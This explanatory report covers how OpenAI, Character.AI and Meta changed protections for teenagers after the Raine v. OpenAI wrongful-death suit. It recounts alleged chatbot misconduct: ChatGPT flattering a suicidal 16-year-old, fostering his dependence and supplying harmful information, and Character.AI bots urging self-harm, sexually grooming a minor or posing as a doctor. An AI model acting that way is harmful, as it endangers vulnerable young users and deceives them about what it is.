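# How other AI companies changed teen safety after Raine v. OpenAI

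## The Raine lawsuit and the other pressures on chatbot companies in 2025

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Raines' son Adam, a high school student in California, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Afterward, several of OpenAI's competitors changed what teenagers can do with their products. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters and then paused teenagers' access to them. Other developers, including Google and Anthropic, revised their age checks or their handling of suicidal users.

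The Raine lawsuit was one of several pressures on chatbot companies in 2025, so these changes may not all have been reactions to it. The day before the Raines filed, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the industry about children's safety. Over the next nine weeks, federal regulators opened an inquiry, the Senate held a hearing, California passed a law and members of Congress introduced a bill.

In this report, an AI character is a chatbot with a persona created by a company or its users. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. It includes age prediction, where software infers from behaviour and account data whether a user is a minor, and age verification, where the user supplies proof such as an identity document. Parental controls are settings that let parents limit or see a teenager's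 use of a service. Crisis response is what a chatbot does when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answered

The *Raine v. OpenAI complaint* (2025), filed by the family's lawyers from the firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project, argues that Adam's death was the predictable result of how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he was using. It cites a memory feature, on by default, that stored personal details and used them to tailor replies. It also cites human-like expressions of empathy, flattery that affirmed whatever he expressed, and replies that kept the conversation going at any hour. According to the complaint, he was eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT.

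The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could have seen what was happening. Its moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, they write, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16, yet the company's systems never ended a conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. They also criticise the safety testing. Citing OpenAI's own later figures, they say GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a self-harm test with single prompts and 73.5 per cent with longer dialogues.

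Besides damages, the Raines want the court to impose a list of changes on ChatGPT:

- mandatory age verification
- parental consent and parental controls for minors
- an automatic end to any conversation about self-harm or suicide methods
- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- refusals that users cannot get around
- warnings about psychological dependency
- an end to marketing to minors without safety disclosures
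- quarterly audits by an independent monitor

The list is the most concrete description available of what a company would do if it were responding to this lawsuit in particular. The later *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* keeps the product liability, negligence and unfair competition claims.

OpenAI first responded publicly on the day of the filing, with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. This is close to the lawyers' point about long dialogues. OpenAI did not name Adam Raine and referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases".

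Three months later, OpenAI denied responsibility in court. Its central factual claim, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), was that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), added that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The Raines' lawyers themselves allege that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources while continuing to supply harmful information, so the number of referrals does not settle whether the design was defective.

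In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other suits against OpenAI petitioned to have their cases managed together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted it on 3 February 2026, joining twelve cases in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and stayed all twelve until a coordination trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). Only two of the eight cases in the original petition involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026): the Raines' and that of the family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17.

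By August 2026 the proceeding had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft alongside OpenAI as a defendant. Neither the February order nor MLex's summary of the August one gives a trial date. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four more suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the Tech Justice Law Project expects to join the proceeding, and eight separate suits filed by state attorneys general the same day. Florida had sued in June. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) reports that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, which suggests that no court had decided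 the question by then.

### OpenAI's own measures as a yardstick

OpenAI changed its product well before any court could order it to. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. A parent emails an invitation to a teenager aged 13 or older, and once their accounts are linked, the parent can switch off features such as memory and chat history. OpenAI also notifies the parent if its system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. This is weaker than the parental consent the Raines want, because parents who never link an account don't receive these alerts.

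OpenAI next turned to crisis response. On 27 October, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, by its own measurement, work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its own standard.

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025 and began using it in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the hours of activity, usage patterns, conversation topics and the age the user gave. Adults mistakenly placed in the teen settings can leave them by proving their age to an outside verification service. The Raines instead want everyone to have to prove their age before using ChatGPT.

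On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures into a single offering, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its settings and rules switch on automatically when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or the software estimates that the user is under 18. Parents can set Quiet Hours and Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode. The alerts now also cover eating disorders. The rules bar ChatGPT from speaking romantically to minors, fostering their emotional reliance on it or suggesting that it has feelings. These rules address some of the design features that the Raines blame.

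How well any of it works is disputed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, gave the product its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", on 7 October 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch (Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer a crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that one was needed. Test accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

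Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in explicit crisis for up to an hour, but no parental alerts arrived. Four alerts did arrive during weeks of broader testing. The institute infers from this that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of a message.

Four alerts are weak evidence for that inference. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, but others linked for longer also produced no alerts. The before-and-after comparison is less reliable because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens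 an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

### The pressures on the whole industry

Some of the pressure on chatbot companies began before the Raine case. Families had been suing Character.AI since October 2024, and on 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

That report prompted 44 attorneys general to send a letter to about a dozen AI companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, on 25 August 2025, one day before the Raines filed their lawsuit. They wrote mainly about sexualised conversations with children, but also cited earlier lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm or violence. They said they would hold the companies accountable for knowingly harming children. The letter created no new legal duty, but its signatories enforce their states' consumer protection laws.

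On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots. Anthropic and Microsoft received no order. The FTC acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test and monitor their chatbots for harm before and after release, limit harm to children, and enforce their age restrictions. It also asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and handle personal information from conversations.

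Five days later, on 16 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on harm from AI chatbots. Matthew Raine testified alongside two mothers who had sued Character.AI. OpenAI announced its plans for age prediction on the morning of the hearing.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has the longest history of these measures. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to crisis services, and operators must publish it. This duty covers users of every age.

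SB 243 adds further duties when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, in long sessions, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Predicting users' ages may give a company the knowledge that triggers the duties to minors, so the statute arguably gives companies a reason to prepare protections for minors but also a reason not to try too hard to identify them.

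Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user. It would also create criminal penalties for knowingly offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The bill goes much further than SB 243, but it has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

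The attorneys general's letter and the bill that became SB 243 came before the Raine filing. The FTC's orders, the Senate hearing, the signing of SB 243 and the GUARD Act came after it.

### Three questions about cause

A change that follows the lawsuit need not have followed from it. Three questions help to separate the two for each company.

1. *Did the company cite the case?* A direct reference would be good evidence, but silence is weak evidence the other way. A company has little reason to tie its product to a competitor's wrongful-death suit. Even OpenAI, the defendant, announced its parental controls without naming Adam Raine.

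2. *Was the work under way before 26 August 2025?* OpenAI's record shows why dated documents count for more than later recollections. On 2 September it wrote that it had begun building family features "earlier this year", which may be true, but by then it was a defendant with an interest in saying so. Its reminders to take breaks in long sessions are a firmer case, because OpenAI had announced them in a post from early August. Even work that predates a lawsuit may reach users sooner because of it.

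3. *Does another pressure fit the change better, in time and in content?* Limits on romantic roleplay match the attorneys general's letter more closely than they match the Raine complaint. A published suicide protocol, or a break reminder every three hours, points to SB 243. Alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts are on the Raines' list and are not among SB 243's duties. The match will rarely be exact, because the pressures fed one another: when senators heard evidence on the industry as a whole in September, Matthew Raine was one of the witnesses.

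## Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk with AI characters, which users often model on celebrities or fictional figures. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. On 29 October 2025, nine weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, meaning back-and-forth conversation with no fixed task or script. By then the company had been fighting lawsuits over harm to children for a year.

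### Lawsuits and earlier safety changes

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, No. 6:24-cv-01903). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year, aged 14. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate that chatbots designed to seem human and keep children engaged had manipulated and sexually groomed him in his last months.

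Two Texas families filed a second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, on 9 December 2024. They also sued Google, its parent Alphabet and Character.AI's two founders, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The children were 11 and 17. The families allege that a chatbot told one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025).

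In May 2025, three months before the Raines sued OpenAI, the Florida court let most of Garcia's claims proceed, so Character Technologies faced a possible trial over a teenager's death. The company immediately sought permission to appeal, arguing that its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from generative AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

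Character.AI had already been adding protections for minors. On the day Garcia sued, it introduced changes meant to keep minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It released a separate chat version for teenagers in 2024, and in March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager spent on the platform and which characters they talked to. It also added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources.

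At one point Character.AI blocked certain characters on under-18 accounts. Reporters at Futurism found that they still worked on an adult account, and pointed out that children could get around any age limit by claiming to be over 18 at sign-up.

More parents sued in federal court in mid-September 2025. By the time of the ban, five had taken legal action, two of them over a child's suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*.

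### How the ban worked

The company phased out open-ended chat over four weeks. It first limited users it identified as under 18 to two hours a day, then planned to lower the limit to zero by 25 November. Some heavy users got short grace periods, according to Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience*.

Teenagers could still use the app to read their old conversations, but not add to them, and to make images, videos and streams with characters. The main replacement for unlimited private chat was Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format. A teenager picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then moves through a branching plot with AI-generated pictures.

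The company first used age prediction to identify users under 18. Its own model analyzed users' conversations and other activity on the platform, along with information from connected social media accounts, according to an Ars Technica report, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The model also used their choice of characters, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that, until the cutoff, the company moved users flagged as minors to the teen version of its chat.

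The company combined its model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Face or document checks came last, for users whose age remained in doubt. This order spares most adults from handing over an identity document, but a minor whose activity looks like an adult's may never have to prove their age.

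In the third part of the announcement, Character.AI promised to set up and fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit that would research safety in AI entertainment.

Character.AI described its measures as more conservative than those of its peers, which was accurate for open-ended chat. OpenAI introduced new parental controls but still let teenagers talk freely with ChatGPT.

### Why the company acted

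In its announcement, the company said it had seen news reports about what teenagers might encounter when chatting with AI, and that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company had previously focused mostly on removing harmful content from conversations, but with the ban it treated the conversations themselves as a possible source of harm. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive in June, told The New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

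Character.AI did not cite the Raine case. Futurism noted that the company's post also did not mention the several lawsuits pending against Character.AI. Anand declined to discuss those lawsuits.

Character.AI introduced its teen version, limits on sexual dialogue and emails to parents before 26 August 2025, with the earliest changes made on the day of Garcia's suit. There is no comparable evidence that it was working on the ban before 26 August. When Anand took over, he told CNN that the company was "doubling down on trust and safety", but he also described a future in which users would create stories and conversations with characters. His description does not suggest that the company was already planning to end teenagers' conversations, though he was speaking about users in general.

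Other pressures fit the ban better than the Raine lawsuit does. The Raines sought tighter controls on teenagers' use of the chatbot and did not ask OpenAI to stop minors from chatting. The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, is much closer to the ban, but the senators introduced it only one day before the announcement. Character Technologies may have known the bill was coming, but it could hardly have planned the whole change in a day.

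The company's own explanation is more plausible. The FTC inquiry had covered Character.AI since September, and Senate Democrats had questioned the company about safety in April. Several states had begun investigating it after a 2024 wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old boy, according to a court notice that state attorneys general later filed.

Character.AI had also received bad press. According to Nolan, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in October 2025 that a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. Around the same time, Disney demanded that the company remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

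Much of this pressure, especially from the states, stems from the lawsuits by Garcia and the other families. The Raine case added to public concern, but there is little evidence that it determined what Character.AI did, and the company would have had strong reasons to act without it.

### Objections to the ban

Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project, represents several families suing Character.AI, and her organisation also helped file the Raine complaint. She called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. Garcia called the age checks "meaningless" unless the company disclosed how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The company had named some of the methods, but parents would also need to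 know how often the model mistakes a minor for an adult, which the names don't reveal.

Jain also worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a character. The four-week reduction and continued access to old chats partly address this concern. Still, four weeks gives teenagers who relied on a character for support little time to adjust, and branching stories are a poor substitute for a character they could confide in.

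Her broadest objection was that the company had left in place the design features that foster dependence, for adults and for children who get past the ban. An age-based ban cannot address this because it protects only users the company identifies as minors and leaves the underlying product unchanged.

In 2026, Character.AI outlined further measures to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to support and to monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella (2026) in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Because these measures concern crisis response and oversight, they also reach adults, but they don't change the personas or the open-ended format. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company, alleging that one of its characters presented itself as a licensed doctor.

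### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. The settlement in Garcia's case meant that no jury would decide whether the company's design had contributed to her son's death.

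On 8 January Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman argued that the ban, which had already taken effect, had not solved the problem. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children can still reach open-ended chat "by entering in a fake birthdate" and by other workarounds, and that Stories lets minors set up scenes with explicit relationships and violence.

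The allegation about birthdates deserves some caution. Coleman describes the restriction as applying only to people who report that they are under 18, but the company said it would also infer age from behaviour. If its model works, a false birthdate should not be enough to avoid the restriction. Outsiders could check this with test accounts, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT, but no independent test of this kind appears to have been published.

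The number of minors affected by the ban is also uncertain. The company said less than 10 per cent of users reported being under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Kentucky's complaint draws on company records that listed more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025. More than 2.1 million of these, or just under 10 per cent, had a declared age under 18.

The first figure covers users and the second covers US accounts, but both rely on the age that people gave when they signed up, so their agreement is limited evidence that either is accurate. Both miss children who claimed to be adults. The attorneys general say that the lack of adequate age verification between 2022 and 2025 probably led the company to record many minors as adults. Ten per cent is therefore better read as a minimum.

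### Bankruptcy and the ban's effect on the business

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer. Anand had already left for Disney, and his successor, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration.

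Adams told the court that the company spent several months from October 2025 restricting minors' open-ended chats before ending them completely. This took longer than the four weeks it had announced, perhaps because of the grace periods or because age checks were introduced gradually. Adams said the platform had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) that Adams did not say whether those figures date from before or after the ban.

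Press reports and Kentucky's complaint had reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. If both numbers are right, the platform lost about 8 million users. The ban could account for roughly 2 million of them if every self-declared minor left. The other 6 million would need another explanation, such as minors who had registered as adults or users who disliked other changes to the product. The two totals may also come from different ways of counting, so the drop is uncertain.

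Revenue grew over the same period, with no sign that the ban caused a collapse in income. Monthly advertising sales rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, and subscriptions reached $2.8 million. The company had launched advertising only in mid-2025, so sales might have grown faster without the ban.

Computing costs were a much larger problem. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. That is about $7 million a month, more than the $5.3 million the company earned in its best month. Salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million over the same period. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

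Protecting teenagers does not by itself explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Lawsuits and regulators also discouraged investors, who might otherwise have covered the losses for longer.

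### What the sale means for the ban

The bankruptcy exposed a weakness in the ban: nothing obliged a new owner to keep it. Two days after the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that the restriction "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time". They had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it filed, without success. Their conditions for a buyer included:

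- age assurance that does not rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats
- crisis safeguards
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no use of chats to train models beyond what users, and parents, validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

The court did not make these terms part of the sale process. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules, and the court approved the rules on 4 November. Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the standard contract for prospective buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions. The judge could still impose conditions when he approved the sale.

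Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app, offering $10 million. Its backers had formed the company on 13 November, one day before Character Technologies selected it. The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that Character Technologies reveal who was behind it, and Character Technologies named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The proposed deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer, Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

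By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to reject the auction. The data for sale included chat histories linked to users' profiles and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The states cited the company's privacy policy, which says it does not sell personal information. But Bot Mutiny has noted that the bankruptcy safeguard the states invoked applies only if a company promised not to transfer user data, and that Character.AI's policy says it may transfer that data.

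On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence that covers some of the company's technology but not the app or users' chats.

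In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the sale would transfer no under-18 accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. This meets part of the states' objection, and it suggests that teenagers will lose the old chats they could still read after the ban. But the exclusion can protect only users the company has correctly identified as minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age model missed them, their conversations would be transferred along with those of adult users.

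The buyer promised to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards" but did not mention the ban on open-ended chat. As of 5 December, the sale still needed the court's approval. Judge Shannon had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

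## Meta's parental controls and its pause on AI characters for teens

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, offers teenagers a general assistant called Meta AI. Until early 2026, the company also let them talk to AI characters. Character.AI had acted after a year of lawsuits from families, but Meta came under pressure largely because of its own written rules for chatbots, which became public twelve days before the Raines sued OpenAI.

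### The internal guidelines

Reuters revealed the rules on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Its reporters had reviewed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that sets out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters text. They also allowed it to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

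The minimum age for Facebook and Instagram is 13. The limit therefore covered children who were not supposed to have accounts, and the wording that Reuters quoted contained no equivalent limit for users aged 13 to 17.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so it is hard to dismiss the passages as one employee's mistake. However, according to the document, its examples were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". They marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate from its chatbots.

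Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to share the revised document.

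On 18 August the Texas attorney general announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating characters, for allegedly misleading people into thinking their chatbots were mental health tools (Capriel, 2025, *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*). The letter from 44 attorneys general followed a week later.

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, also wrote to Meta. In the letter, which his office published, he objected that Meta had revised the rules only because of Reuters, and that the rules repeatedly covered hypothetical conversations with children whom Meta claims to keep off its platforms. Meta says it made the deletions after receiving the reporters' questions, which supports his first objection.

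### Limits on topics and characters

Meta announced new limits within about a week of the Raine filing. By 2 September 2025 it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romantic subjects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI And Meta Say They’re Fixing AI Chatbots*. The chatbots would direct them to expert resources instead.

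Meta also restricted teenagers to a small group of AI characters. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang described these characters as focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies.

Blocking a subject makes a chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice, but it can leave a distressed teenager with little more than a referral. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would instead pass the most distressing conversations to more capable models. By October, Meta was describing its own rule more narrowly. Mosseri and Wang wrote that characters should avoid "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, which allows some discussion.

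Ryan McBain, a senior policy researcher at RAND, had just published a study of how three other companies' chatbots answer questions about suicide. He called the changes at OpenAI and Meta encouraging but "incremental steps". He argued that without independent safety benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public still had to rely on companies to regulate themselves. McBain had not tested Meta's chatbots, so he was commenting on the company's announcement, not on how well the new limits worked. But his point about self-regulation applied to Meta, which had just refused to show reporters its revised rules.

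In mid-October Meta announced that teenagers' Instagram accounts would by default show only what might appear in a film rated PG-13, a familiar US rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The same standard would apply to AI chats, so chatbots were to avoid responses that would feel out of place in such a film.

A film rating covers content such as sex, drugs and dangerous stunts. It does not measure whether a teenager is becoming dependent on a chatbot, which is one of the harms the Raines allege.

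The comparison also caused trouble with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film industry body behind the ratings. On 16 April 2026, after reaching an agreement with the MPA, Meta edited its October announcement to refer to "movie ratings for ages 13+". It also added a note that the MPA did not work with Meta on the settings, does not rate anything on Instagram and does not endorse Meta's approach. Meta made a similar correction to another post on 7 May. The notes make clear that Meta alone decides what counts as suitable, but they do not indicate that its chatbots began answering differently.

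### Controls for parents

On 17 October 2025 Mosseri and Wang announced three controls for parents who supervise a teenager's account. Parents could switch off all one-on-one chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. They would also see the topics their teenager discussed with the characters and with Meta AI, but not the conversations. Meta planned to release the controls early in 2026, starting with Instagram in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

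Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would not be able to switch off Meta AI. Meta's reason was that the assistant provides useful information and educational opportunities, with protections for teenagers on by default. But a general assistant can also hold an open-ended chat, as ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, so Meta's planned off switch did not cover its product most similar to the one he used.

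Children's advocates were sceptical of Meta's motives. Three days before Meta announced the parental controls, Josh Golin, executive director of the nonprofit Fairplay, described the company's film-rating plan as an attempt at "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and at reassuring worried parents.

Parental controls also leave much of the work to parents, who have to know that supervision exists, set it up and act on what they learn. A teenager whose parents do none of this gets only the default protections. Mosseri and Wang acknowledged that parents "already have a lot on their plates" and promised tools to make things simpler. They also stressed that the controls came on top of automatic protections. This is their stronger point, because these apply to every account that Meta identifies as a teenager's.

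It is unclear how many families use supervision. Meta reported in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) that the number of US teenagers enrolled had more than doubled since the previous year, but it gave no total. If few were enrolled before, most teenagers would still not have a parent supervising their accounts.

### The January 2026 pause

On 23 January 2026, before it had released any of these controls, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". The pause applied to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday, and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction software identified as likely teenagers.

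Meta's pause was narrower than Character.AI's ban because it removed the AI characters but still let teenagers chat with the Meta AI assistant. Meta also described the pause as temporary.

Meta explained the pause by saying that it was building a new version of its characters and that the parental controls would apply to that version. This is partly convincing, since there is little point in building controls for a product that is about to be replaced. But it does not explain why teenagers lost the old characters while adults kept them.

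The plans for the new version do not explain the pause either. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the new characters for teenagers would keep to topics like education, sport and hobbies. Mosseri and Wang had already described teenagers' existing characters in almost the same terms.

Meta's court dates may help explain the timing. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the announcement came a week before Meta, TikTok and YouTube were due to stand trial in Los Angeles over their apps' harms to children. Meta was also due to stand trial in early February in a child safety lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general.

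Chatbots had come up in the New Mexico case, and Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about them, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), which cited Wired. This falls far short of proving that the trials caused the pause, because lawyers often try to exclude evidence they consider irrelevant or prejudicial.

### What Meta released in 2026

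Meta released the first of the October controls, which covered its AI assistant, in April 2026. Parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram gained a tab listing the topics the teenager had raised with Meta AI in that app over the past seven days. A parent can open a broad topic such as "Health and Wellbeing" to see whether the teenager discussed fitness, physical health or mental health. Topics appear even if Meta AI declined to answer.

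Parents see no more than ten topics at a time, and teenagers can see the same list, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. This design protects some of a teenager's privacy but limits what a parent can learn, because a topic like "mental health" could mean a school assignment or a crisis.

Meta added alerts for the more serious cases. In February 2026, Instagram said it would notify supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, as Ortutay (2026) reported. On 16 July, Meta extended the alerts to conversations with Meta AI, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). The Meta AI alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

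Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person reviews every flagged conversation before Meta alerts the parent. Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

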